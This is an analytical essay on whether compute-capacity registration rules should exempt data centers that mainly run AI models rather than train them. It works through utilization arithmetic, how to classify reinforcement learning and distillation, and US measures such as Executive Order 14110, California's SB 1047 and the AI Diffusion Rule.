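# Whether capacity-based registration should exempt data centers that mainly run AI models

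## What a capacity threshold measures, and the argument for an exemption

Capacity-based registration legally requires owners to tell the state about a data center if its computing hardware exceeds a set size. Governments and researchers have proposed this requirement largely to learn who could train the most powerful AI models. But the hardware that trains models can also run them, and much of the world's AI hardware is used to answer users' questions, write their code and operate their software agents. Whether owners of data centers that mainly run models should have to register is an open question.

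### Chips, operations, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centers, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results, and each multiplication or addition counts as one operation. The number of operations measures an amount of work, while operations per second measure speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the operations that go into a model to the distance a car has traveled. Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse because rules use both. A threshold for models usually counts the operations spent on training, while a threshold for facilities counts operations per second.

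A cluster is a group of accelerators that can work as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the word even to chips in different places, but notes that the chips are usually in one large data center because distance slows communication. A facility may hold several clusters, and its installed capacity is the most operations per second that all its accelerators could perform, whatever they are being used for.

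An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is computation that changes the weights. The model processes data, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats the process. Fine-tuning an existing model is also training, and so is reinforcement learning, although the model also generates large amounts of output during reinforcement learning. Inference is computation that runs a model with fixed weights to produce an answer, an image or an action. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run. But a popular model gives so many answers that its inference can eventually use several orders of magnitude more computation than its training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The same chip can be used for training and inference, and NVIDIA (2022) advertised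 the H100 from the start for its speed at both.

### Registration and licensing

Registration requires an owner to tell the state that a facility exists, and usually where it is and how much computing power it has, whereas licensing requires the owner to get permission. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring notification but not a licence (Federal Register, 2024). A company that acquired a cluster above the threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to notify the bureau at the next quarterly date and then answer any questions within 30 days. President Trump later revoked the executive order behind the proposal, but the proposed threshold is still a convenient example.

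Other designs set very different thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry of data centers with an example threshold of one megawatt of power, enough for about 1,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states require reports on every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Beyond registration, monitors would restrict large sites to activities that the agreement permits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies registration to chip makers and relies on licensing to enforce it.

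Some reporting duties are unrelated to dangerous models. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. A second bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, would make operators disclose their ownership and their power and water use. Operators could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). A duty to report can therefore carry heavy penalties without letting the state decide whether a site may operate.

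An owner exempt from licensing may operate without permission, though the state may well know about the site, whereas an owner exempt from registration need not tell the state that the site exists.

### One cluster, two uses

The 2024 proposal would have covered a cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity is a mode that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the numbers in a fixed pattern. Language models in actual service do not use it, according to Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is the figure with sparsity. The ordinary, "dense" rate is half of that, about 989 trillion, or very nearly 10¹⁵. The threshold in chips is therefore

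10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s.

The proposal named no bit length, but the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on it. The H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips would reach the same total at 8 bits. The sums below use the 16-bit rate, as do most published measurements of training. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), an estimate by a research group that studies trends in AI, puts power use at up to 1,500 watts per H100, including servers and cooling. A cluster at the threshold could then draw as much as 150 megawatts.

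Suppose the owner uses the cluster to train a model. Chips never sustain their theoretical maximum, because they wait for data, for each other and for restarts after faults. Engineers express the shortfall as utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines as the fraction of peak operations that the model's own computation uses. With utilization at 40%, 90 days of training (about 7.8 million seconds) come to

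10²⁰ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, recent frontier models (the most capable of their time) took around 10²⁶ operations to train. The cluster could perform that many in about 29 days.

The 40% figure is realistic for large runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38% to 43% on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for much smaller runs on H100s, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 18% on newer NVIDIA chips, including the slow periods after restarts. At those two rates, the 90-day total would be 4.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, respectively, and either is enough to train a model on the scale that Ostrovsky describes.

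Now suppose the same owner, with the same chips, serves an existing model to the public. A language model produces text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Each active parameter costs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. (In training the cost is about six, since the software must also work out how to change each weight.) Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, and 10% utilization. A token then takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and the cluster generates

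(10²⁰ × 0.10) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 50 million tokens per second.

That is 100,000 answers of 500 tokens every second, or about 8.6 billion a day. ChatGPT's users were sending roughly a billion messages a day when Epoch AI made its estimate.

Utilization is lower in serving because, for each token it generates, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with each weight. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, attributes the gap between advertised and usable speed to this bottleneck. In a worked example in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a chip using 80% of its memory bandwidth is close to fully busy but reaches only 12% of its arithmetic peak.

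Operators recover some of the loss by handling many users at once, so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them. Yuan and Long, who are arguing for a different kind of chip, calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users before arithmetic limits its speed. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that spreads its tokens over many specialized sub-networks, the number is about 4,700. They estimate that utilization for that model is 0.6% on a single server of eight H100s and 20% to 25% in DeepSeek's own service, which spreads the model over 144 chips. At utilizations from 0.6% to 25%, 100,000 H100s would generate between 3 million and 125 million tokens per second with the 100-billion-parameter model. The serving figure is therefore much less certain than the training figure. It also excludes the computation needed to read prompts, which is trivial for a typed question but considerable for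 a long document or a body of code.

The training cluster and the serving cluster would both have reported a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Over 90 days, the training cluster performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and produces a new model. The serving cluster performs about 8 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter as many, and runs a model its owner already had.

That number is a loose guide even to how much serving a site can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in the year to November 2026, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

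### Why regulators count capacity all the same

A regulator can establish installed capacity before a facility has run anything. Chips have published specifications, and their buyers have invoices. A site with 100,000 chips needs permits, a grid connection and a large cooling plant, all of which take time to arrange and leave records. Sastry and colleagues argue more generally that computing hardware is physical, countable and detectable, and comes from a supply chain with very few firms at its critical steps, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Someone who knows a cluster's specifications can also calculate in advance, as above, how large a model it could train.

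Outsiders already do a version of this without legal powers. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and tracks them while they are still under construction. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 large US sites at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of other chips as a number of H100s. On average, that is nearly twice the 2024 threshold per site, if each site's chips form one cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents "hard to hide" and says intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large.

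How a data center is used is much harder to establish from outside than its capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and projects 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative", and it does not specify whether the chips train models or serve them. Epoch AI first published estimates of chip sales and ownership, and added estimates of who uses the chips only in September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

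An owner's report would show more about how a data center is used than a satellite image can, but an owner can report a use only after it has begun, and the report goes out of date. Cloud companies rent much of their hardware to customers, who can change what they run from one week to the next. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it, and that learning this would require owners to monitor and report on their customers' computing, which raises privacy problems. Installed capacity, by contrast, changes only when someone adds or removes chips. A regulator that wants to know about a facility before its first large training run, without inspecting anyone's workloads, has few quantities other than capacity to use.

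### The argument for an exemption

A capacity threshold is convenient in this way, but it treats the two clusters alike. The case for treating them differently concerns the inference-dominated data center, where inference makes up most of the AI computation, by a stated measure over a stated period. This case has four premises.

1. Registration exists to give warning of facilities that could train a dangerous new model.
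2. An inference-dominated data center is not such a facility.
3. Regulators can tell inference-dominated data centers from others.
4. Registering them costs more than the information is worth.

If all four hold, the law should exempt these sites.

The premise about purpose draws on a common argument in the literature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme that combines reports on large data centers with notices of individual training runs, so that the state knows of every frontier run on its territory and is satisfied that it is safe. Sastry and colleagues explain the focus on training. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster, but a single copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and people can share or steal the weights, so a regulator has little hope of finding every place where the model runs. On this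 view, the training site is where the state has its best chance of noticing a dangerous model in time to act, and the state learns where such sites are through registration.

A supporter of exemption then argues that running a model with fixed weights creates no new model. After a year of serving, the site holds the weights it began with or weights trained elsewhere. Any danger in those weights arose where they were trained, and if the training site's owner registered, the state has already received a warning. The argument combines a fact about the site's workload, that it is mostly inference, with a claim about what the site could do.

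The third premise is that a regulator can correctly identify which sites qualify for the exemption, and do so at a tolerable cost, using owners' declarations, customer contracts, operating records or physical differences between the sites. The regulator would have to catch deliberate deception as well as honest error, since an owner with something to hide would have a strong reason to claim the exemption.

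The last premise compares the burdens of registration with its benefits. The burdens are the owner's time, the regulator's time, and the risk of gathering sensitive facts in one place. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government record of who uses how much computing power would be an unusually attractive target for spies. The benefit is whatever the state could do with a list of large inference sites that it could not do without one.

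The premises about purpose and inference sites together imply that the rule is over-inclusive, because it covers facilities that do not present the risk it addresses. Over-inclusion alone would not justify an exemption, since legislators often accept some of it when sorting the cases would cost more than covering them all. The premises about sorting and cost are meant to answer that objection. The argument applies only to registration that has the purpose named in the first premise. It does not support exempting inference sites from the two bills on power, water and environmental footprint, because a site that serves a chatbot also needs electricity and cooling.

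## What counts as an inference-dominated data center

If a definition refers to "a stated measure over a stated period," the regulator must choose the measure and the period. The regulator must also decide what counts as one data center and how large a majority "most" requires. Any of these four choices can determine whether a site qualifies.

### Measure, period, unit and cut-off

Consider a site with 100,000 H100s. From January to March, its owner trains a model on 60,000 of them and serves users with the other 40,000. For the rest of the year, 90,000 chips serve users and 10,000 fine-tune models for customers. Suppose again that chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 10% in serving.

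The simplest measure is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip assigned to one use for one hour. By this measure inference takes 40% of the first quarter and 90% of each later one, so its share for the year is

(40 + 90 + 90 + 90) ÷ 4 = 77.5%.

Inference's share is much lower when measured in operations, because a chip performs four times as many operations per hour in training as in serving. If one unit is the number of operations the site could perform in a quarter at peak speed, training uses 0.36 units over the year and inference uses 0.31, so inference accounts for 46% of the total.

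| Inference share of | January–March | Each later quarter | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 40% | 90% | 78% |
| Operations | 14% | 69% | 46% |

With a cut-off of one half, the site is inference-dominated over the year if measured by accelerator-hours, but not if measured by operations. It does not qualify by accelerator-hours in the first quarter alone, when its training chips perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a frontier model by Ostrovsky's figure.

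Operations are the natural measure for a rule about training, since thresholds for models already use them, but they are hard to count well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares a method that starts from the hardware, as the sums above do, with one that starts from model size and the amount of data. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the example's owner could choose a method that made training look 1.4 times smaller, the annual inference share would rise from 46% to 55% and the site would qualify. It would also qualify, at 68%, if its engineers raised utilization in serving from 10% to 25%, with no change in its training.

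Tokens are a worse measure. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, so counting tokens gives inference a larger share than counting operations does. If all its models are the same size, the example site's inference share for the year is 72% by tokens. An owner could raise the share further by running a very small model heavily, because its tokens would count as much as any others despite needing less computation. Energy would probably give a share between those for operations and accelerator-hours, since a chip waiting for memory draws less power than a busy one, but more than a quarter as much. However, a site's electricity meter does not separate training from inference.

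Accelerator-hours are easier to record, because an operator's software already assigns chips to jobs and cloud companies bill by the hour. But operators keep spare chips ready for busy periods, and if those idle hours count as inference, an owner can raise the data center's inference share by leaving chips idle. A rule could avoid this by counting only the hours in which a chip is working.

The period used to measure inference's share matters because large training runs are temporary. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a run at two to four months, so a yearly average dilutes it with many months of serving. A calendar quarter is closer to the length of a run, but the owner can choose when to start. If the example's three-month run began in mid-February, inference would average about 65% in each of the two quarters the run overlapped, and the site would pass in both. A rolling 90-day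 period would prevent this because one such period would line up with the run whenever it started.

The choice of unit can hide training in a similar way. If the 60,000 training chips form their own cluster, that cluster's inference share for the first quarter is zero, while the whole site's share is 40%. If the owner has three more sites of the same size that only serve users, the company's share for the quarter is 85%. "Operator" is also ambiguous. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A company-wide share could therefore cover everything a data center owner rents out to its many tenants, or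 everything one tenant rents from many owners.

The example site, at 77.5%, would pass a 75% cut-off but fail an 80% one. A stricter cut-off helps only partly, because it limits the share of accelerator-hours spent on training, not the total amount of training. A site with 100,000 H100s that devoted 90% of its accelerator-hours to inference all year would still put about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations into training. A site a tenth of the size with the same inference share would put in a tenth as many.

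### How reinforcement learning mixes the two

Reinforcement learning is difficult to classify because it runs a model in order to change it. The process is a loop with four steps.

1. Generate: copies of the model, all with the same weights, work on a batch of tasks and produce several rollouts for each.
2. Score: a program or another model grades the rollouts, for example by running the code in them against a set of tests.
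3. Update: the training software works out how to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and changes the weights slightly.
4. Reload: the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate, and the loop starts again.

The first step, generation, is inference when considered alone. A developer can also run generation and updating on separate groups of chips. The generating chips then never calculate changes to the weights and only receive updated weights from time to time.

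The share of the work that goes to generation depends on the measure here too. At two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it, generation accounts for 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, of the operations if the developer trains once on every rollout. At utilizations of 10% for generation and 40% for updating, its share of accelerator-hours is

(2 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.10 + 6 ÷ 0.40) = 20 ÷ 35 ≈ 57%.

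Developers may generate more rollouts than they use, because a model learns little from a task it always solves or always fails. If they generate four rollouts for every one they use, generation accounts for 57% of the operations and 84% of the accelerator-hours. These figures exclude scoring the rollouts.

The published figures from 2025 and 2026 are only indirect evidence of the real share. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing. To estimate the cost of training runs, they assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, against 15% to 35% for earlier stages, because reinforcement learning is "inference-heavy". Their appendix gives a lower range of 1% to 10%. The case with four rollouts for each one used has an overall utilization of 15%, which is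 within the first range, but that range is an assumption and cannot establish the share. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1 went to the stage after initial training, which includes reinforcement learning, but they do not divide that 20% between generation and updating.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system, learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took about 10¹¹, so generation accounted for more than 99% of the total. The system searched through many possible continuations before each move, so this figure is a poor guide to language models.

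A site's status could depend on whether the regulator counts rollouts as inference. Suppose the example's 60,000 training chips do reinforcement learning from January to March and spend 84% of their time generating rollouts. If rollouts counted as inference, inference would make up about 90% of the site's accelerator-hours for that quarter instead of 40%, even though the site was training a new model.

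Erben and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this result. They wrote it for the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations faces extra duties unless its developer can rebut a presumption about its capabilities. Under their rule, a computation counts as training if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates inputs for those updates that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because they reflect the model's current behavior and would be much less useful for training a different model. The same reasoning suits registration, where it would count generating rollouts as training even at a site that did nothing else and sent the results elsewhere for the updates.

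### Cases near the line

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training a later model. Erben and colleagues would not count its production as training if other developers could reuse the data. They add that an auditor could hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model had written, or which model wrote them. But they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count as training. The European Commission's later guidelines (2025), which have an annex on training compute, also include synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

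The practical difficulty for a data center is that its operator may not know how an output will be used. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to help train its own models. The chips that produced those answers were running inference for a customer, and the answers became training data only when the customer later used them that way. A register could reasonably count synthetic data that the operator or its tenant makes for training, but neither of them could be expected to foresee what every user will do.

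MiniMax's method is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. Updating the student is training. Erben and colleagues also count the teacher's computation as training if the teacher supplies its probabilities for each possible next token, but they would treat finished text from the teacher as ordinary synthetic data. This distinction is weak because a developer can store the probabilities for a fixed text and reuse them to train a second student.

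The Commission's guidelines go further and add the teacher model's training compute to the student's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This makes sense in a rule about models, since the student inherits abilities from the teacher's training. It doesn't help classify a data center, because the teacher may have been trained years earlier in another country.

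Fine-tuning for customers is training, but a typical job is small. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, around 1% of the initial training. In the example, the 10,000 chips that fine-tune from April to December could complete about 270 jobs of that size. Measured by share of accelerator-hours, those 270 jobs count the same as one run of nearly 10²⁶ operations, though the single run would be far more relevant to a regulator looking for dangerous new models.

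Rules for models deal with this by ignoring small modifications. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a lower threshold of 15% for US rules, because they find a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute. To apply either threshold at a data center, the operator would need to know how much compute each job uses and how much was used to train the model it started from.

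Evaluation runs, which test a model with fixed weights, are inference as long as nobody trains on the answers, even if the developer uses the results to decide whether to continue a training run. Erben and colleagues leave failed experiments out of a model's total because they contribute nothing to its final weights, but a register of sites should count them as training, since the chips were training something. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers over periods in 2024 and 2025, they put the share at 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, so an owner who reported only final runs would leave out most R&D compute.

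Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, raise a different problem. They use a lot of hardware. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 was split about equally between recommenders and frontier AI. A site that runs a recommender may also retrain it every night on the latest clicks. If the retraining takes 8 hours on all of the site's chips, the site is two-thirds inference over a day but entirely training overnight. Yet a better ranking of advertisements is not the kind of new model that registration is meant to give warning of. A rule could count only the training of general-purpose models, but it would then have to specify whether the total includes the hours spent on recommenders. Including them would make it easier for a mixed site to qualify as inference-dominated, because general-purpose training would be a smaller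 share of the total.

A lab's own AI agents, which write its code and help with its research, are the most awkward case. The agents run on fixed weights, so the rule that Erben and colleagues propose would count their work as inference unless the lab trains on the results. But the lab may be using the agents to build a more capable model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A site full of such agents could count as inference-dominated even if all its work was AI research, as long as the experiments ran elsewhere. To exclude such a site, legislators would have to define the exemption by the purpose of the computation as well as its type, and purpose is harder to check from outside.

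### Estimates of the inference share

No estimate covers the whole industry. The best ones cover single developers and divide computing between R&D and inference for users. R&D includes evaluation runs and generating synthetic data, so its share is not the same as training's. Most of the estimates are also based on spending, which is closer to a measure of accelerator-hours than of operations because developers mostly rent their chips by time.

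| Developer and year | Inference share | Method | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About a quarter | Subtracting Denain and Wu's figure for R&D, $5 billion, from the total | Reported cloud computing bill, $6.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Epoch AI's reading of reported figures | Computing that OpenAI uses |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | Epoch AI's inference from press reports | Training and inference costs, $6.8 billion |

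Epoch AI published the even split for OpenAI in September 2026 and says that R&D took the larger share a year earlier, which agrees with the first row. The figure for Anthropic is less direct. Epoch says the press reported $4.1 billion for training, revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch treats the training figure as all of the R&D compute and the $2.7 billion as all inference compute. If some of the $2.7 billion paid for other things, the inference share was below 40%.

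The two companies' figures also cover different sets of chips. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models on their own services. Anthropic's figures include the chips used for those sales because Anthropic pays for them, but OpenAI's figures exclude the chips Microsoft used because OpenAI did not pay for them. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's chips for this purpose equaled 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding them would raise OpenAI's inference share for 2025 from 50% to 60%.

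Converting accelerator-hours to operations would lower all of these shares. If accelerator-hours were split evenly, with utilization of 40% for R&D and 10% for inference, inference would account for only 20% of the operations. The real share is probably higher because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments waste time on failed jobs and waiting. If R&D averaged 20% utilization, the inference share would be 33%.

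The best company figures for 2026 are totals that do not separate training from inference. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the US public. It shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that this sum covers both training new models and serving customers. He also calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of such spending rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A shift toward inference could have contributed, but so could higher prices or more efficient serving.

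These shares are not a reliable guide to data centers in general. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Other users probably include smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and makers of recommender, video and robotics systems. Google says about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves Google's models to companies and rents capacity to customers for their own purposes.

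Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, about 1.8 times as much as their total speed on 8-bit operations. Epoch combined chip sales with an index of how fast chips run models to calculate how much agent work the chips could do. The figure is not an estimate of the inference share, because the same chips could have spent the year on training.

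Most forecasts cover total computing or demand rather than the share used for inference. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, but that figure is not broken down by use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* projects that, if current trends continue, a shortage is likely soon, particularly for the long inputs that agents work with. A shortage would make each chip kept for research more expensive and give developers a reason to move chips from research to paying customers. But a developer that cut its research too far would risk losing those customers to a better model, so it is hard to predict whether the inference share will rise or fall.

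## How US rules have separated training from running models

Since 2023, US officials and legislators have several times had to consider how to treat inference sites, in rules with different purposes. An executive order and a proposed regulation called for reports on large clusters, a California bill would have made cluster operators check their customers, and two sets of export rules put conditions on access to chips. The drafters considered what the hardware could do or restricted particular uses of it, and in one case they exempted a particular kind of software. None of the capacity thresholds depends on how much of a site's work is inference.

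### Clusters that could train a model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Until the department set its own conditions, the requirement covered machines in a single data center with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI". The department's 2024 proposal kept the 10²⁰ figure, raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-center condition. It also changed "for training AI" to "for AI training, without sparsity".

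Those last words are ambiguous. The rule may cover any cluster able to perform that many training operations per second, or only capacity that the owner uses to train models. The table applies both readings to a cluster of 150,000 H100s, which has a capacity of about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits.

| What the cluster is doing | If the rule means "able to train" | If the rule means "used to train" |
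|---|---|---|
| Training a model on every chip | Covered | Covered |
| Serving a chatbot on every chip | Covered | Not covered |
| Training on 90,000 chips, serving on 60,000 | Covered | Not covered if only the training chips count |
| Nothing yet, because it is new | Covered | Depends on the owner's plans |

In the mixed case, the training chips have a capacity of 8.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under the threshold, yet in 90 days at 40% utilization they would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

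The wording suggests that the requirement covered clusters able to train models, even if their owners didn't use them for training. A cluster's theoretical maximum depends on its hardware and doesn't change with what the owner runs. Companies could also have to report a cluster while it was still only planned, before it had any use to report. The bureau's Federal Register notice said it was collecting information from companies that were developing advanced models, planned to develop them, or had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. A company could be in the last group without intending to train a model.

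The proposal also had a trigger for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold could reach that total within a month, so a capacity trigger that also required training would have covered few additional owners.

The narrower meaning has some support. In January 2024, the bureau collected information under the order through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing advanced models or planning to. Its proposed follow-up questions were about training, the protection of weights, and safety tests, and a company that only rents out chips could answer few of them. A lawyer for an inference site might also argue that the drafters would have left out "for AI training" if it excluded nothing.

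Even if the phrase refers to ability, it would still exclude clusters of chips that can only run models, since those chips have no capacity for training. It also affects which advertised speed an owner should use, because chips are often fastest in number formats that suit inference better than training. The next two words of the proposal, "without sparsity", also concern the choice of speed. Read this way, the whole phrase is an instruction about measurement, and it would not have exempted a site full of H100s just because they were all running models.

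Such a site might have had little to report. The order required owners to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. They had to report on training, weights and safety tests only if they were also developing a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security. The proposal was less clear on this point, since the bureau planned to send questions on all those topics to every company that notified it.

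The bureau defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", and expressly included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so this definition probably leads to the same result as the rule Erben and colleagues propose. The bureau did not define inference, and did not need to, because its threshold was based on ability.

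The notice, the best-known US proposal, only partly fits the premise that registration exists to give warning of sites that could train a dangerous new model. The bureau did want to know about dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. But its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to collect information about industries that support national defense. Much of its reasoning concerned supply: whether US companies could provide advanced models for military equipment and cybersecurity software, whether those models would work reliably, and whether the government needed to stimulate their development. A list of inference sites would have had some value for these purposes, because the military needs chips to run a model long after its training has ended.

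President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Industry groups had commented on the bureau's proposal before the comment period closed in October 2024, but the bureau had not issued a final rule, and the quarterly notifications never began.

California's legislature wrote a clearer definition in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models that it passed in August 2024. The bill's definition of a computing cluster used the order's 10²⁰ threshold and networking speed, and covered clusters that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". Because that wording plainly refers to ability, a cluster of H100s that had never trained anything would have met the definition.

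The bill did not create a register. An operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model", whether or not the customer was training one. A covered model was initially defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At 10% utilization, 100,000 H100s serving a chatbot perform 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. The operator would then have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

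Under this design, the law would have covered an inference site, and its operator would have had to find out what its largest customers were doing. The operator is better placed to do that than a state agency, though it has a commercial reason not to press a large customer too hard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people were deploying them in high-risk settings. That objection does not support exempting inference sites, since their purpose is to run deployed models.

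### Reporting every chip while restricting training

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which distinguished more sharply between training and inference than earlier export controls. The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and put new controls on some models' weights. Companies could avoid applying for a license for each shipment by becoming "validated end users", which the US government vets in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the conditions for those that run data centers.

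Under paragraph 7, a validated company needed the bureau's authorization to train an advanced model outside a list of close US allies and partners, or to rent out infrastructure for such training to a company from outside the list. "Advanced" meant that the model fell in a particular export category, which covered unpublished weights from training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. The same paragraph allowed a validated company to sell access to models or rent out infrastructure for inference, and the bureau committed not to prohibit this unless it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

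Suppose a validated US company had a data center with 50,000 H100s in Brazil, which was not on the list. It could use every chip to serve an advanced model to customers, but it could not train a new one there. It could fine-tune an existing advanced model if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. This limit lies between the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest and the one-third in the European Commission's guidelines. Like any percentage limit, it has the weakness of allowing more fine-tuning for models that took more operations to train. The company could use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model that took 10²⁶ to train, but if the model took 4 × 10²⁶, it could use 10²⁶, as many as an entire training run at the threshold.

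Paragraph 10 applied to all covered chips, regardless of their use. Every February 1 and August 1, a validated company had to give the bureau a complete account of its chips, and those of its parent companies and subsidiaries, by facility, type and quantity. It also had to report its total computing power and any chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold. The report did not have to cover the chips' workloads, so the company in Brazil would have filed the same chip count whether it was serving a chatbot or breaking the rule on training.

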